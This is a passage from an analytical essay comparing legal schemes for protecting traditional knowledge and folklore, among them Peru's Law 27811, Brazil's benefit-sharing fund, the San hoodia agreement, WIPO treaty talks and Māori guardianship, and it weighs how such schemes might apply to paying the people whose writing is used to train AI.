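By 1980 eleven countries, including Tunisia and Guinea, had put folklore into their copyright laws, and WIPO observes that all of these laws treated it as the heritage of the nation. In Djibouti, a company that wants to record folklore for profit needs the copyright office's permission and pays half the royalty that a comparable protected work would earn. The office must spend the money on cultural and social purposes that benefit the country's authors, so a songwriter in the capital may gain from a song that a herding family preserved.

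The Model Provisions of 1982, written by UNESCO and WIPO, gave communities a better position by protecting folklore under a separate law instead of treating it as a copyright work. A user needs permission only when the use is both for gain and outside the traditional setting, so villagers can go on singing and selling as they always have. Each country chooses whether a state authority or the community gives permission. An authority may charge fees, which it must spend on national culture or folklore, while a community can set its own terms. No permission is needed for teaching or for borrowing from folklore to create an original work.

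Under that last exemption, an outside composer could turn the lullaby into a hit and owe nothing. An AI company might not get the same treatment, because the exemption covers an author's original work, and in many legal systems it is doubtful that a machine-generated song has an author. The provisions influenced national laws, mostly in Africa, but never became an international agreement. UNESCO and WIPO convened experts in 1984 to consider a treaty, but the experts thought it premature.

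An AI version of this approach would let a ministry license a nation's writing to developers and keep the fee. It could bargain better than any single writer. But most of the writers are alive and own their copyrights, so they would have good reason to object. Given the record on folklore, they would also have little reason to expect the money to reach them.

### Peru's twenty-year window

Peru enacted a more careful mixture in August 2002. Law 27811 covers Indigenous peoples' collective knowledge of the properties and uses of plants and other biological resources. A company that wants to use this knowledge commercially must get consent from an organization representing the people who hold it and sign a license. It must also set aside at least 10 percent of its gross sales, before tax, for a Fund for the Development of Indigenous Peoples. Because the charge is on sales, a company with a profit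 margin of 8 percent before the charge would lose money.

The law also covers knowledge that is already public. Article 13 of *Law N° 27811* (El Peruano, 2002) treats collective knowledge as public domain once mass media have made it available to people outside the communities, or once the uses of a plant are widely known there. If that happened within the previous twenty years, a company that sells products based on the knowledge still owes the fund a percentage of its gross sales. For example, if a botanist published a remedy in 2015 and a drug company began selling a pill based on it in 2026, the company would owe a share even if it learned of the remedy only from the publication. After the twenty years, anyone may use the remedy for free.

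Publication therefore immediately ends a community's power to refuse, while the duty to pay ends only later. Nobody has to prove that the botanist broke a promise, which is often impossible decades afterwards. The money goes into a fund for all Indigenous peoples, so nobody has to decide which village deserves it. The article does not set the percentage or specify whether the twenty years are counted back from the first sale or from each later one.

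A twenty-year window like Peru's would suit AI training data fairly well, because people wrote most of the web within the last two decades. It would also answer the complaint that much of what models learn is older than anyone alive, since grammar and proverbs would be free. But a country that applied the rule to the whole web would still have to decide who benefits, whereas Peru could name a class of beneficiaries in advance.

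### Use now and pay a set price

Jerome Reichman, a law professor at Duke University, developed the best-known liability rule for this field. He designed it for small innovations that don't qualify for a patent, such as a plant breeder's new tulip, which competitors can copy as soon as it is on sale. An exclusive right would stop others from improving the tulip, but without any right the breeder would have little reason to develop another. Reichman and the economist Tracy Lewis later applied the rule to traditional knowledge.

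Under Reichman's scheme, which he calls a compensatory liability regime, the originator can stop outright copying for a short time. A competitor who improves on the innovation needs no permission but pays a modest royalty for a limited number of years. The originator can use the improvement on the same terms. Suppose an association of healers publishes a recipe for a wound salve, and a company finds a preservative for it. The company may sell its version at once and might owe the healers 4 percent of sales for ten years. If the healers want to add the preservative to their own salve, they pay the company a similar royalty.

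The scheme protects new knowledge better than old. Reichman's royalty rewards current innovators and expires after some years, whereas many communities want protection that lasts as long as they do. The scheme is also designed for holders who are willing to sell. For sacred knowledge, a liability rule amounts to a forced sale, because the user may proceed even if the holder objects.

No country has adopted Reichman's scheme as its general law on traditional knowledge, but the idea behind it survives elsewhere. India's government has considered a similar compulsory license for AI training. A liability rule suits AI in one respect, because the developer doesn't need to find a million owners before starting work. But the developer does have to find them by the time payment is due, and the model doesn't contain a list of them.

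### What paying public domain rules have done

A paying public domain avoids the search for owners. Victor Hugo, among others, promoted the idea in the nineteenth century, arguing that publishers of dead authors should support young writers. The governments that tried it mostly applied it to old works in general, including folklore.

Argentina introduced its rule in 1958 to finance the National Arts Fund, which makes loans and grants to artists. The fee applies to works whose copyright has expired, including foreign ones, so a theater in Buenos Aires could owe money for staging Shakespeare. By design, none of the money goes to the author's heirs. When President Javier Milei's government proposed abolishing the fund in December 2023, artists protested and the government backed down.

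In Algeria, the national copyright office manages both public domain works and the traditional cultural heritage. Anyone who exploits them needs its authorization, and pays a royalty if the use is for profit. Officials can therefore veto the use of a folk song, which they might do to protect a community's sacred music or to keep a dissident singer off the radio.

A 1941 Italian law imposed a charge on public performances of works that were out of copyright. Italy repealed the charge at the end of 1996, in a decree that dealt mainly with taxes and public accounts. This suggests that officials had come to see it as a minor tax rather than a way of supporting culture. Any fee that goes to the treasury risks being seen the same way.

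Italy has since revived something similar through its cultural heritage code, which lets museums charge for commercial images of works in their collections. In 2022 a court in Venice ordered the German company Ravensburger to stop selling a jigsaw puzzle of Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man* without a license. In 2024 a court in Stuttgart held that Italy could not apply the code outside its territory. A paying public domain has the same limit when it covers folklore. Algeria can charge a record label for sales in Algeria, but it has no claim on what the label earns in the United States, where most of the money may be.

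Governments seldom publish revenue figures that separate folklore from other old works, so it is hard to tell whether the fees have raised more than they cost to collect. A country can run such a scheme for decades, as Argentina did, but the money helps artists in general, and there is little sign that any reaches the communities whose songs and designs attracted outsiders.

### General taxation

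A general tax needs even less information, because the tax office already knows who the taxpayers are. Because it collects from whoever gained, it fits the argument that those with the most capital gain the most from an open resource. It also fits Sanders's aim of sharing with the whole public, though he prefers a stake in the companies to a tax on their profits. It does not help a people that wants to stop a use of its knowledge, and it does little for a writer who wants a reward in proportion to what they wrote.

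Taxes have played almost no part in the debate over traditional knowledge, mainly because of where companies pay them. A drug company that profits from a Peruvian remedy pays most of its tax in the countries where it books its profits, which may not include Peru. Most of the revenue from a tax on AI profits would likewise go to the few countries that host the leading developers. The United States could share its revenue among Americans, but Kenyans would get some only if the United States chose to give it to them.

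Voters may also forget why the tax exists. Once the money is in the general budget, a later government can spend it on roads. That may be a good use, but it isn't a repayment to the people who made the training data.

### Three tiers of knowledge

Negotiators in WIPO's IGC have tried to match the legal form of the claim to how far the knowledge has spread. IP-Watch (2018) reported that the officials who edit the draft text then had three tiers in mind: restricted knowledge, including what is secret or sacred; "narrowly diffused" knowledge; and "widely diffused" knowledge. The latest draft defines narrowly diffused knowledge as knowledge that its holders don't keep secret but outsiders cannot easily obtain. Widely diffused knowledge is easily accessible to the public. A ceremony open only to initiates would be secret, a planting method that only neighboring farmers have seen would be narrowly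 diffused, and the use of turmeric on wounds would be widely diffused.

WIPO's draft *The Protection of Traditional Knowledge* (2025) contains several competing versions of Article 5, which sets out what protection consists of. The version written by the officials editing the draft has two levels. Where a community's customary law restricts access to knowledge, the community has an exclusive right to authorize or prevent its use, along with rights to a share of benefits, credit and respectful treatment. Where customary law leaves access open, the community keeps the rights to benefits, credit and respectful treatment but cannot refuse use, which is close to a liability rule.

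Another version keeps the three tiers but weakens the duties in each. Governments "should encourage" control over secret knowledge and, "as a best practice," benefit-sharing for narrowly diffused knowledge. Both provisions apply only to users who learned the knowledge directly from the community. For widely diffused knowledge, governments would only try to archive and preserve it. Two other versions exclude knowledge that is widely known outside the community. One of them consists mostly of model contracts, voluntary codes and public awareness campaigns.

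The rival versions treat leaked knowledge differently. If an anthropologist publishes a secret ceremony, a test based on customary law still protects it because the community's own rules haven't changed, whereas a test based on diffusion moves it to a lower tier of protection as soon as the book sells. One bracketed clause, which the members have not agreed, is meant to remedy this by compensating communities whose knowledge spread through misappropriation.

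"Secret" also has two definitions. Under one, the community's own laws and practices determine what is secret. The other is the usual test for trade secrets, which requires that the knowledge have commercial value because it is secret. A prayer that nobody would ever sell would fail that test, which is the mismatch Rose identified.

An obscure proposed exception, which may be the most important clause for AI, would excuse any use of knowledge that the user obtained from a printed publication. One proposed definition of misappropriation also excludes knowledge acquired by reading books. Language models learn about communities almost entirely from published text, so a treaty with such clauses would give communities very little protection against AI developers, especially if courts counted web pages as publications. The test based on customary law would instead be hard for developers to follow,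 because they would have to know the rules, many of them unwritten, of thousands of communities before they could tell which pages to leave out.

### Why there is still no treaty

The committee works by consensus, so any group of states can block a text. It has finished one treaty, the 2024 agreement on disclosure in patent applications, after nearly twenty-five years of talks. That treaty creates no new right to stop a use or to be paid for one, which is probably why states agreed to it.

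African states want a binding treaty that gives communities rights they could enforce against users in court. The European Union wants what it calls a measures-based approach, in which governments agree to take suitable steps of their own choosing. In June 2025 it repeated that any agreement should be non-binding and consistent with existing intellectual property law, and that many points in the drafts were not yet mature, according to the Council of the European Union's *51st session of the WIPO Intergovernmental Committee on Intellectual Property* (2025). The United States has concentrated on evidence. With Japan, it proposed that WIPO send its members a questionnaire on their existing national laws, as IP-Watch's *WIPO IGC seeks progress on Traditional Knowledge, Cultural Expressions* reports.

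Countries holding these positions met in March 2026, at the committee's first session with an Indigenous chair, Laine Fisher, a Māori from New Zealand. The committee spent the first three days mostly on presentations about national experience. Developed countries found them useful, and the EU asked for at least two more days of them at the next session. South Africa, for the African Group, objected that they had taken time from negotiations, contrary to the committee's mandate. The group also asked who would pay for the American questionnaire, how it would work and how long it would take. China admitted that the session had made no substantive progress and said nobody needed to wait another twenty-five years.

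In *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled*, Namboodiri (2026) blamed the developed countries for the delay. The article was written for Third World Network, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The questionnaire may well be a delaying tactic, but the request is reasonable, since a treaty ought to draw on what national laws have achieved and few governments publish the results. The timing is harder to defend, because the committee began a quarter of a century ago.

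Delegates could not agree on whom a treaty would protect. Some states keep "Peoples" in "Indigenous Peoples" in brackets because peoples have a right to self-determination under international law. Indigenous representatives said they were disappointed that the brackets remained. They can speak at the sessions but cannot propose text themselves, and the voluntary fund for their travel had so little money that it paid for only two of them to attend. According to WIPO, a call for donations at the previous session had raised 2,392.95 Swiss francs.

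The committee sent the drafts on traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions to its next session unchanged. WIPO's *Brief Summary of Documents* (2026) lists the same two texts, and the same American proposal, for the session of September 16 to 25. By early December, nobody had reported an agreed text from that session. The committee could not have adopted a treaty there in any case. Under its mandate, set out in WIPO's *Report on the Intergovernmental Committee on Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources* (2025), it meets once more in the spring of 2027. In July 2027, WIPO's General Assembly will judge how mature the texts are and decide whether to call a diplomatic conference, where states adopt treaties, or continue the talks.

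### The output levy and the French bill

Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam, has proposed a levy on the outputs of generative AI. He models it on the paying public domain because that system's fees can support living authors.

Senftleben's levy would fall on AI companies whose text, images or music can replace human work. They would owe it without anyone having to inspect their models or show which works they had used in training. Collecting societies, which already gather royalties for authors and musicians, would receive the money and spend it on social and cultural support for human creators. He justifies the levy on the ground that machines replace authors, which is close to the argument about harm to a living craft. A novelist who loses commissions to a chatbot could get help from the fund even if the chatbot's developer had never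 copied the novelist's books.

A levy on outputs also has a practical advantage over a tax on profits, because a country can charge it on sales to its own residents, wherever the developer is based. But it is hard to decide which outputs count. A generated pop song obviously competes with musicians, but the same model also writes emails, tax advice and computer code, often in a single subscription. Like the paying public domain, the levy would help only professional creators, so someone who wrote forum posts for ten years would get nothing. Senftleben's levy remains an academic proposal.

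In September 2023, a group of French deputies led by Guillaume Vuilletet proposed a related idea in a bill. It would have required developers to get authors' permission before using protected works. If a machine then produced a work without direct human involvement, the rights in that work would have belonged to the authors whose works made it possible. If nobody could determine the source works, the company operating the AI system would have paid a tax to collecting societies, at a rate the bill did not set.

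The French bill's structure resembles Peru's, with consent where the link to the maker is intact and a collective payment where it is broken. But developers can rarely trace an ordinary output to its sources, so the tax, which the deputies wrote as a fallback, would have applied to nearly every output. The ownership clause would have given a single generated picture more owners than anyone could consult. The National Assembly never debated the bill, which lapsed when President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the Assembly in June 2024.

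## Deciding who is owed a share

The French deputies resorted to a tax when nobody could find the authors. Schemes for traditional knowledge often stall at the same step, identifying who is owed. A company can sign a contract only with a party that has a name and a spokesperson its members accept, and many communities have neither in a form lawyers would recognize. Neighboring peoples may use the same plant, a border may divide a people, and rival councils may claim to speak for one village. Rose describes plant collectors in Mexico who were willing to pay but whose project collapsed over whom to ask for permission.

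Payments for traditional knowledge are rare, perhaps partly because of doubt about who should receive them. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), lawyers at a firm that advises companies on these rules, counted about $54 million in payments in 103 national reports on the Nagoya Protocol, of which only about $4 million was for traditional knowledge. Some of the gap may arise because companies can study a plant without using traditional knowledge about it, and the reports don't show how much comes from doubt about beneficiaries.

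Communities can settle part of the question before a company arrives. The Nagoya Protocol encourages them to write community protocols, documents that explain their customs and how outsiders should approach them. In a 2026 review of the Nagoya Protocol, the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) reported that the number of these documents is growing, but that they come from relatively few countries and mostly from cooperation and training projects. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity's *Second assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Nagoya Protocol* (2026) reproduces the review with the forum's own amendments.

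### The San and hoodia

The best-known case of a people organizing in time to claim a share is that of the San and the hoodia plant. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state-backed laboratory, began testing hoodia in the 1960s, working from published accounts of how local people used it. In the 1990s it applied for a patent on extracts that dull the appetite. It licensed the patent to Phytopharm, a small British company, which brought in Pfizer to develop a weight-loss drug. Pfizer hoped for a $1 billion market. According to *Rhetoric, Realism and Benefit Sharing*, a study of the case, the San had no part in the patents or the deals.

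British newspapers reported the story in 2001. Phytopharm's head said he had thought the people who discovered the plant had died out, but about 100,000 San were living in southern Africa. In the 1990s San communities in several countries had set up a regional organization, the Working Group of Indigenous Minorities in Southern Africa, and it now authorized the South African San Council to negotiate. Most San live in Botswana and Namibia, so a council from a country with only a few thousand San was bargaining for the rest. The Working Group chose the South African council because the CSIR was a South African body and the San could put pressure on it there.

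The CSIR and the San signed an agreement on March 24, 2003. The CSIR would give the San 8 percent of the milestone payments it received from Phytopharm as the drug completed set stages of development, and 6 percent of its royalties if the drug went on sale. These percentages applied to the CSIR's income, not to sales. If shops sold $100 million worth of pills and the CSIR's royalty came to $3 million, for example, the San would receive $180,000.

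Expectations were high all the same. Cultural Survival, an organization that supports Indigenous peoples, predicted that the San would soon receive more than $1 million. SouthAfrica.info's *Indigenous plant benefits San* estimated that San communities across southern Africa would share milestone payments of 8 million to 12 million rand over four years.

Nobody had established that the knowledge belonged to the San alone. *Rhetoric, Realism and Benefit Sharing* reproduces an early written record of hoodia's effect by the botanist Rudolf Marloth, who ate the plant on a journey and then had no appetite for a day. Marloth was copying a "Hottentot" guide. "Hottentot" was the colonial name for the Khoekhoe, a group of peoples that includes the Nama but not the San, who signed the agreement. The CSIR's contract gave the Nama nothing.

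The first payment to the San was 259,000 rand. Their trust ended up with roughly half a million rand, or less than $100,000, because the drug never reached the market. Pfizer gave up its rights in 2003. Unilever took over the following year, hoping to use the extract in diet foods and drinks, but dropped the project in 2008 over doubts about its safety and effectiveness. In a trial published in 2011, overweight women who took the extract ate no less than women on a placebo, and their blood pressure rose. Other companies sold hoodia pills around the world, many containing little or no hoodia, and most of these companies paid the San nothing.

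The San dealt with the problem of representation about as well as anyone has, but the product they got a share in didn't work. Their agreement shows that a people spread over several countries can act as one party to a contract. But they already had a regional organization, a lawyer and press attention, and the agreement still left out other peoples who knew the plant.

### Brazil's fund for knowledge without a known source

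Brazil's Law 13.123, in force since November 2015, covers genetic resources and the traditional knowledge associated with them. It is based on the assumption that a company often won't be able to name a community as the source of that knowledge. The law treats the origin as identifiable if a user can link the knowledge to at least one Indigenous people, traditional community or traditional farmer, and as unidentifiable otherwise.

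A company that wants to use identifiable knowledge needs the prior informed consent of the community that provides it, and negotiates the benefits with that community. For unidentifiable knowledge, the company needs no consent and pays the National Benefit-Sharing Fund 1 percent of its annual net revenue from the finished product. To protect an industry's competitiveness, the federal government can sign a sector agreement that lowers the rate to as little as 0.1 percent. A company with annual net revenue of 50 million reais from a shampoo would owe 500,000 reais at the full rate and 50,000 at the lowest.

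The law also provides for communities that a contract leaves out. A company that has an agreement with one community must still pay half the standard rate into the fund, on behalf of all the other communities that hold the same knowledge. The shampoo maker would owe the fund 250,000 reais on top of whatever it had promised the first community, however many others there were. The signing community therefore doesn't have to prove that it is the only holder, and the company doesn't have to search for the rest. Under a rule like this, the Nama would have received something from the hoodia patent without having to reopen the San's contract.

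The law's weak point is its definition of unidentifiable knowledge. A company that finds no community doesn't have to ask for consent or negotiate, so it has little reason to look hard. Indigenous organizations objected that all traditional knowledge comes from somebody, and that legislators had not properly consulted them. For agricultural uses, the law doesn't even require a search. It classes the knowledge behind traditional crop varieties and local livestock breeds as unidentifiable, even if the farmers who developed them would be easy to find.

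Brazil found a way to collect money without naming particular beneficiaries, but it has collected very little. According to Van Vooren and Gevrenova, it reported about $2.0 million over some 25 years, or $80,000 a year, though that period began well before the 2015 law. Between 2020 and May 2025 the fund spent at least $315,000 on its own administration, about 16 percent of that total. The fund has had little to share partly because the rates are low and partly because few companies have to pay. Small businesses are exempt, and other companies pay only if they make the finished product and the natural ingredient or traditional knowledge is one of the main sources of its value.

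### Article 10 of the Nagoya Protocol

Brazil can run a fund for untraceable knowledge within its borders, but no country alone can cover knowledge about a plant that grows in four countries, or a remedy that a colonial botanist recorded without saying where it came from. When governments were drafting the Nagoya Protocol, African negotiators pressed for a global mechanism for such cases. Article 10 of the protocol obliges the parties only to consider "the need for and modalities of" one.

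Article 10 covers genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge that occur across borders, or for which nobody can grant or obtain prior informed consent. Hoodia would qualify because it grows in several countries and the San, who know its uses, also live in several. But users' payments through a mechanism under Article 10 would have to support conservation and the sustainable use of biodiversity worldwide. If hoodia had succeeded and its royalties had gone through such a mechanism, the money could have paid to protect a coral reef in Asia, and the San would have had no special claim to it.

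CBD's *Global multilateral benefit-sharing mechanism*, the secretariat's record of the talks, shows that the parties have discussed the idea since 2012. They held an online consultation and an expert meeting in 2013. In 2014 they ordered a study and another expert meeting, which took place in 2016. In 2018 they decided they needed more information and asked for specific cases that ordinary contracts couldn't cover, with an explanation of why not. They also asked the secretariat to commission a second study. At each of their next two meetings, in 2022 and 2024, they postponed the question to the following one.

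The request for specific cases was reasonable but hard to satisfy. If nobody knows who held a piece of knowledge, there is usually no record of who used it and what they earned. Governments also had little to gain. A country with many species can hope to earn more from its own contracts than from a shared fund that spends its money worldwide. A country with many drug companies has no reason to subject them to a new charge. The Cali Fund will also cover much of the material whose source is hard to trace, which makes Article 10 less urgent.

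The protocol also calls for neighboring countries to cooperate when they share a resource or a body of knowledge. The secretariat's review found that such cooperation is still limited and tends to be informal. The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026, during the conference described in CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). They arrived without a fund, a rate or a list of beneficiaries, fourteen years after they first discussed Article 10.

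### The state as trustee

A government can also hold the rights on the community's behalf. It already has lawyers and a treasury, it can sign treaties, and it will outlast the present chiefs and council members. Ghana's Copyright Act of 2005 vests folklore rights in the president "on behalf of and in trust for the people of the Republic." Anyone who wants to use folklore commercially must apply to the National Folklore Board and pay a fee, which goes toward preserving and promoting folklore.

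In private law a trustee must act for the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee doesn't. Under Ghana's act the beneficiaries are the people of Ghana as a whole, so a town whose weavers have made kente cloth for generations has no better claim than anyone else in the country. The state may also take over works that have an author. In 1990 the American songwriter Paul Simon used the melody of "Yaa Amponsah," a classic of Ghanaian dance music, on an album. Ghana's copyright office treated the melody as folklore and collected the money, although the Kumasi Trio had recorded it in 1928 and some people credit the band's leader with writing it.

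The most serious objection to making governments trustees is that the state may be the community's opponent. Botswana has more San than any other country. Its government moved San families out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1997 and 2002, and in 2006 its High Court ruled the 2002 removals unlawful. If governments had been the trustees for hoodia, a large part of the San would have had to rely on the government that was evicting them. Many Indigenous peoples have had land disputes with their governments, though few as open as this one. A government that earns licensing fees also has a reason to license more than a community would like.

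The state has a better claim when knowledge is spread through a whole population. Hundreds of millions of Indians know that people put turmeric on wounds, and no single village could sensibly sign an agreement for the rest. This is one reason WIPO's members still disagree about whether a treaty should protect anyone besides Indigenous peoples and local communities. *Intergovernmental Committee on Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources, Traditional Knowledge and Folklore*, a briefing on the talks, lists that question among the open issues.

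The hoodia trust gave the state a smaller role. According to WIPO's *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing*, the South African San Council appointed three of the trust's members and the CSIR appointed one, while the science ministry sent an observer who couldn't vote. Where no community has come forward, a government could act as trustee for a limited time and hand over the rights and the money when one does, a step Ghana's act doesn't provide for.

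### Authors, a nation or everyone

For AI, the three main candidates are identifiable authors, the public of one country, and everyone alive. The choice greatly changes the size of each payment. The settlement between Anthropic and book authors covers about 480,000 titles. A fund of $10 billion a year would come to about $21,000 for each of those titles, $29 for each person in the United States, or $1.20 for each person in the world.

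Paying identifiable authors leaves out most of the people who wrote the web, and the rules of the Anthropic settlement leave out many published authors too. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, but the settlement covered only those that had a standard catalog number and were registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. A novelist in Nairobi whose publisher had no reason to register in the US would get nothing, even if Anthropic had downloaded the novel. This exclusion is an unintended result of American law, which lets foreign authors sue without registering but reserves the fixed damages that made the case worth bringing for registered works.

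Authors do have organizations that can speak for them. Several Nordic countries allow a collecting society that represents many authors in a field to also license the work of non-members, who can then claim payment. Such a society acts for people who didn't choose it, as the South African San Council did when it negotiated for San in Botswana. Authors in countries without strong societies would depend on foreign ones to find them.

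Brazil's half-rate payment would suit the contributors these organizations miss. When a developer signs a license with a newspaper, the law could also require it to pay into a fund for people whose writing no contract covers. But the definition of "unidentifiable" would matter even more than in Brazil. If text without a known author were cheaper, developers could save money by deleting bylines and web addresses before training. A law could prevent this by treating text as identifiable if the page carried a name when the developer copied it, regardless of what the finished model retains.

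Identifying the contributors to some datasets would be harmful. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, examine models trained on recordings of brain activity, some collected decades ago for clinical studies. They suggest a shift from ownership and copyright toward stewardship and collective governance. Researchers often remove the names from such recordings to protect patients, and a scheme that paid each patient would have to identify them again. A patients' association could receive the money instead, if the patients had some say in who ran it.

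A national public is much easier to define, and an elected government can speak for it. Alaska pays its oil dividend to residents who have lived there for a full calendar year and who apply. But Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, and a dividend for them would leave out nearly everyone else whose work is in the training data. Most of the people whose collective intelligence Sanders invokes lived outside the United States, so his reason for sharing doesn't match the group he would pay. A national dividend would be easier to justify as compensation for harm at home, such as lost jobs.

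Other countries could use a levy like Senftleben's to pay their own publics, but a rich country with many subscribers would collect more than a poor one whose songs and stories fill the archives. People abroad also can't count on the countries where AI developers are based to protect their interests. The Nagoya Protocol requires every party to take measures to ensure that users on its territory obtained traditional knowledge from other countries with consent. The secretariat's review found that many parties had taken no such measures because, they said, they had no Indigenous peoples or local communities of their own, although the duty applies regardless. A government that hosts large AI companies could similarly decide that it has no responsibility to uncredited writers in Kenya or Peru.

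Paying everyone fits the claim that the models learned from humanity, and in principle it leaves nobody out. But more than a billion adults have no bank or mobile money account, and sending someone $1.20 may cost more than that. A global fund would probably spend its money on shared projects, as the mechanism in Article 10 would have done, and somebody would have to choose them. No body represents humanity as a whole. The United Nations represents governments, so each government would in effect become the trustee for its own population, and Botswana's government would again speak for the San.

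A fund for everyone could also weaken the stronger claims of particular communities. A company that had paid into it might argue that it had settled its debt to the San and to every other people whose knowledge is in the training data. To prevent this, the fund's rules would have to state that paying into it does not extinguish a particular community's claim.

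## Asking permission and keeping control of use

Some communities would want to keep their claims outside a global fund because they want to decide what happens to their material, and a fund cannot offer them that. Being paid often conflicts with keeping control. A songwriter who joins a collecting society gets royalties but gives up most decisions about who may play a song. An elder can keep full control of a ceremony by keeping it off the internet, but then earns nothing from it.

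Custodianship is mainly about deciding how something is used, because a custodian answers to other people for that use. An Australian court and a New Zealand tribunal have tried to fit this idea into ordinary law.

### A painting and a clan

In 1978 the Aboriginal artist John Bulun Bulun painted *Magpie Geese and Water Lilies at the Waterhole*. The Ganalbingu people of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, believe that their creator, a long-necked tortoise, came out of the earth at this waterhole. Senior members of the clan gave Bulun Bulun permission to paint the waterhole. As one of its traditional owners, he also had a duty under Ganalbingu law to make such paintings.

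R & T Textiles later imported about 7,600 meters of fabric that copied the painting, and sold more than half of it. When Bulun Bulun sued in 1996, the company admitted that it had infringed his copyright, withdrew the fabric and consented to a permanent ban on further copying. George Milpurrurru, the most senior Ganalbingu, continued with a second claim, which sought no money but asked the Federal Court of Australia to declare that the clan had its own interest in the copyright.

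Justice von Doussa dismissed that claim in September 1998. Under Australia's Copyright Act, the author of a painting owns the copyright, and others share it only if they put skill and labor into the painting itself, so a clan that supplies the story and grants permission is not an author. The artist also did not hold the copyright in trust for the clan, because he had sold the painting and kept the proceeds, and nobody in the clan thought this was wrong.

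But the judge did find that Bulun Bulun owed the clan a fiduciary duty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. Ganalbingu elders let an artist use ritual knowledge only if they trust the artist to protect it. Bulun Bulun could therefore earn money from his painting, but he could not exploit it in ways that broke Ganalbingu law, and he had to take reasonable action against anyone who copied it, which he had done by suing. If he had refused, the clan could have gone to court itself.

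The judge used Ganalbingu law as evidence of the obligations the artist had taken on, and did not make it binding on outsiders. The clan can take action against a textile company only through the artist's copyright, so the clan's protection presumably ends when the copyright does.

The evidence in the case is useful for AI because it describes how the permission a community requires can depend on the use. Bulun Bulun probably could have let a publisher print the painting in an art book without consulting anyone, but all the traditional owners had to agree before it was used on mass-produced fabric. An image generator trained on the painting seems closer to the fabric, since anyone could use it to make unlimited imitations. An archive that accepts recordings on trust might also owe its contributors a duty like the one the artist owed his clan, which could require it to act against a developer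 who misuses the recordings. The case concerned one artist and one clan, and it is uncertain whether courts would extend that duty to archives.

### Māori guardianship and the Wai 262 report

Māori call a guardian of this kind a kaitiaki, and the guardianship kaitiakitanga. In 1991 six Māori claimants complained that New Zealand law let other people use their knowledge, plants and art without regard to the guardians. They took the claim, known as Wai 262, to the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates breaches of the treaty Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The Māori text of the treaty promises tribes full authority over their treasured things, or taonga.

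Twenty years later, the Waitangi Tribunal (2011) agreed that the law kept guardians from doing their duty. It also held that full authority is not always possible in modern New Zealand, and that the government must weigh tribes' interests alongside those of other citizens. It recommended a new commission to protect Māori cultural works against offensive uses and unauthorized commercial ones.

*Protecting Taonga Works* (Anyon-Peters, 2018) explains that the commission would have treated two kinds of work differently. A taonga work has guardians, an ancestry and a story. A "taonga-derived" work only borrows a Māori element, such as the stylized spiral in Air New Zealand's logo. Anyone could object to an offensive use of either kind, such as a chief's facial tattoo on a toilet seat, even if the design was already in the public domain. For any other new commercial use of a taonga work, the user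 would first have to consult its guardians or get their consent. Guardians could list themselves in a public register so that users could find them.

Under these rules, a company selling AI pictures of a particular ancestor's tattoo would have to approach the guardians, while one selling generic spirals would only have to avoid giving serious offense. Many AI pictures would be hard to classify, because a model can blend a design that has guardians with many that don't.

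Anyon-Peters argues that the Tribunal gave guardians too little. Registration would confer no legal rights, and a company could consult the guardians, ignore them and still face no claim from them. Offense is also a high bar, since a use can violate Māori custom without outraging anyone. The NZ Herald reported that the scheme would not give guardians a veto, because their interests had to be balanced with those of rights holders and the wider public. That balance is reasonable for an airline's logo but harder to defend for a design that became public against its guardians' wishes.

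The government had implemented none of the recommendations on cultural works by 2018, and the responsible ministry's page *Protecting taonga works and mātauranga Māori* (MBIE, 2019) still listed the subject as future work. Parliament did act on plants, passing a 2022 law that lets a Māori committee block breeders' rights over native species where the harm to guardians would be too great. The politics have since become less favorable. *Government rejects tribunal call to halt treaty clause review* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government refused the Tribunal's call to halt changes to treaty clauses in many statutes, including the Data and Statistics Act. Two months later, Tukaki's *Protecting Māori Knowledge* (2026) announced a new book that returns to the 2011 proposals.

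### Terms that communities write themselves

Without waiting for a statute, Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, invited people in 2018 to read Māori phrases aloud. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech. Because each recording came with the sentence the speaker had read, the station could train a speech recognition model. The first version got about 86 percent of words right, and later versions about 92 percent. The station's article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* presents its language technology as guardianship in practice.

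Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the station's language tools. Outsiders may get access if their intentions fit Māori customs and values, but the license bars particular uses. The station remains guardian of the tools, and whoever submits recordings for processing remains guardian of those recordings. The license is meant to protect the data, the models trained on it and the tools built from those models, whereas most data licenses deal only with the data.

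The station decided against open access for a reason much like Chander and Sunder's. Most Indigenous people lack the money and equipment to benefit from a public resource, so by opening everything "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally," as the license puts it. Te Hiku therefore decides who gets access. Whether a use fits Māori values is a broad test that would be hard for a judge to apply, but it works well when the station applies it before sharing anything.

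That kind of control requires staff. Te Hiku Media explained in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its small team could not answer every request and would give priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. Karaitiana Taiuru, who writes about Māori data, has proposed five more licenses based on Te Hiku's. More choice would help communities with different needs, but a developer combining material from several communities would have to satisfy every license.

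The license binds only people who accept it to get access, so it doesn't cover recordings that someone finds elsewhere. OpenAI's speech model Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 1,381 hours of audio labeled as Māori, more than four times as much as Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in 2018. OpenAI gathered its training audio from the internet and needed no agreement with the station.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Researchers had already promoted rules for making data easy to find and reuse, and the alliance wanted them to also ask who gains from the reuse and who may refuse it. The principles are binding only if an institution adopts them or a funder makes them a condition of a grant.

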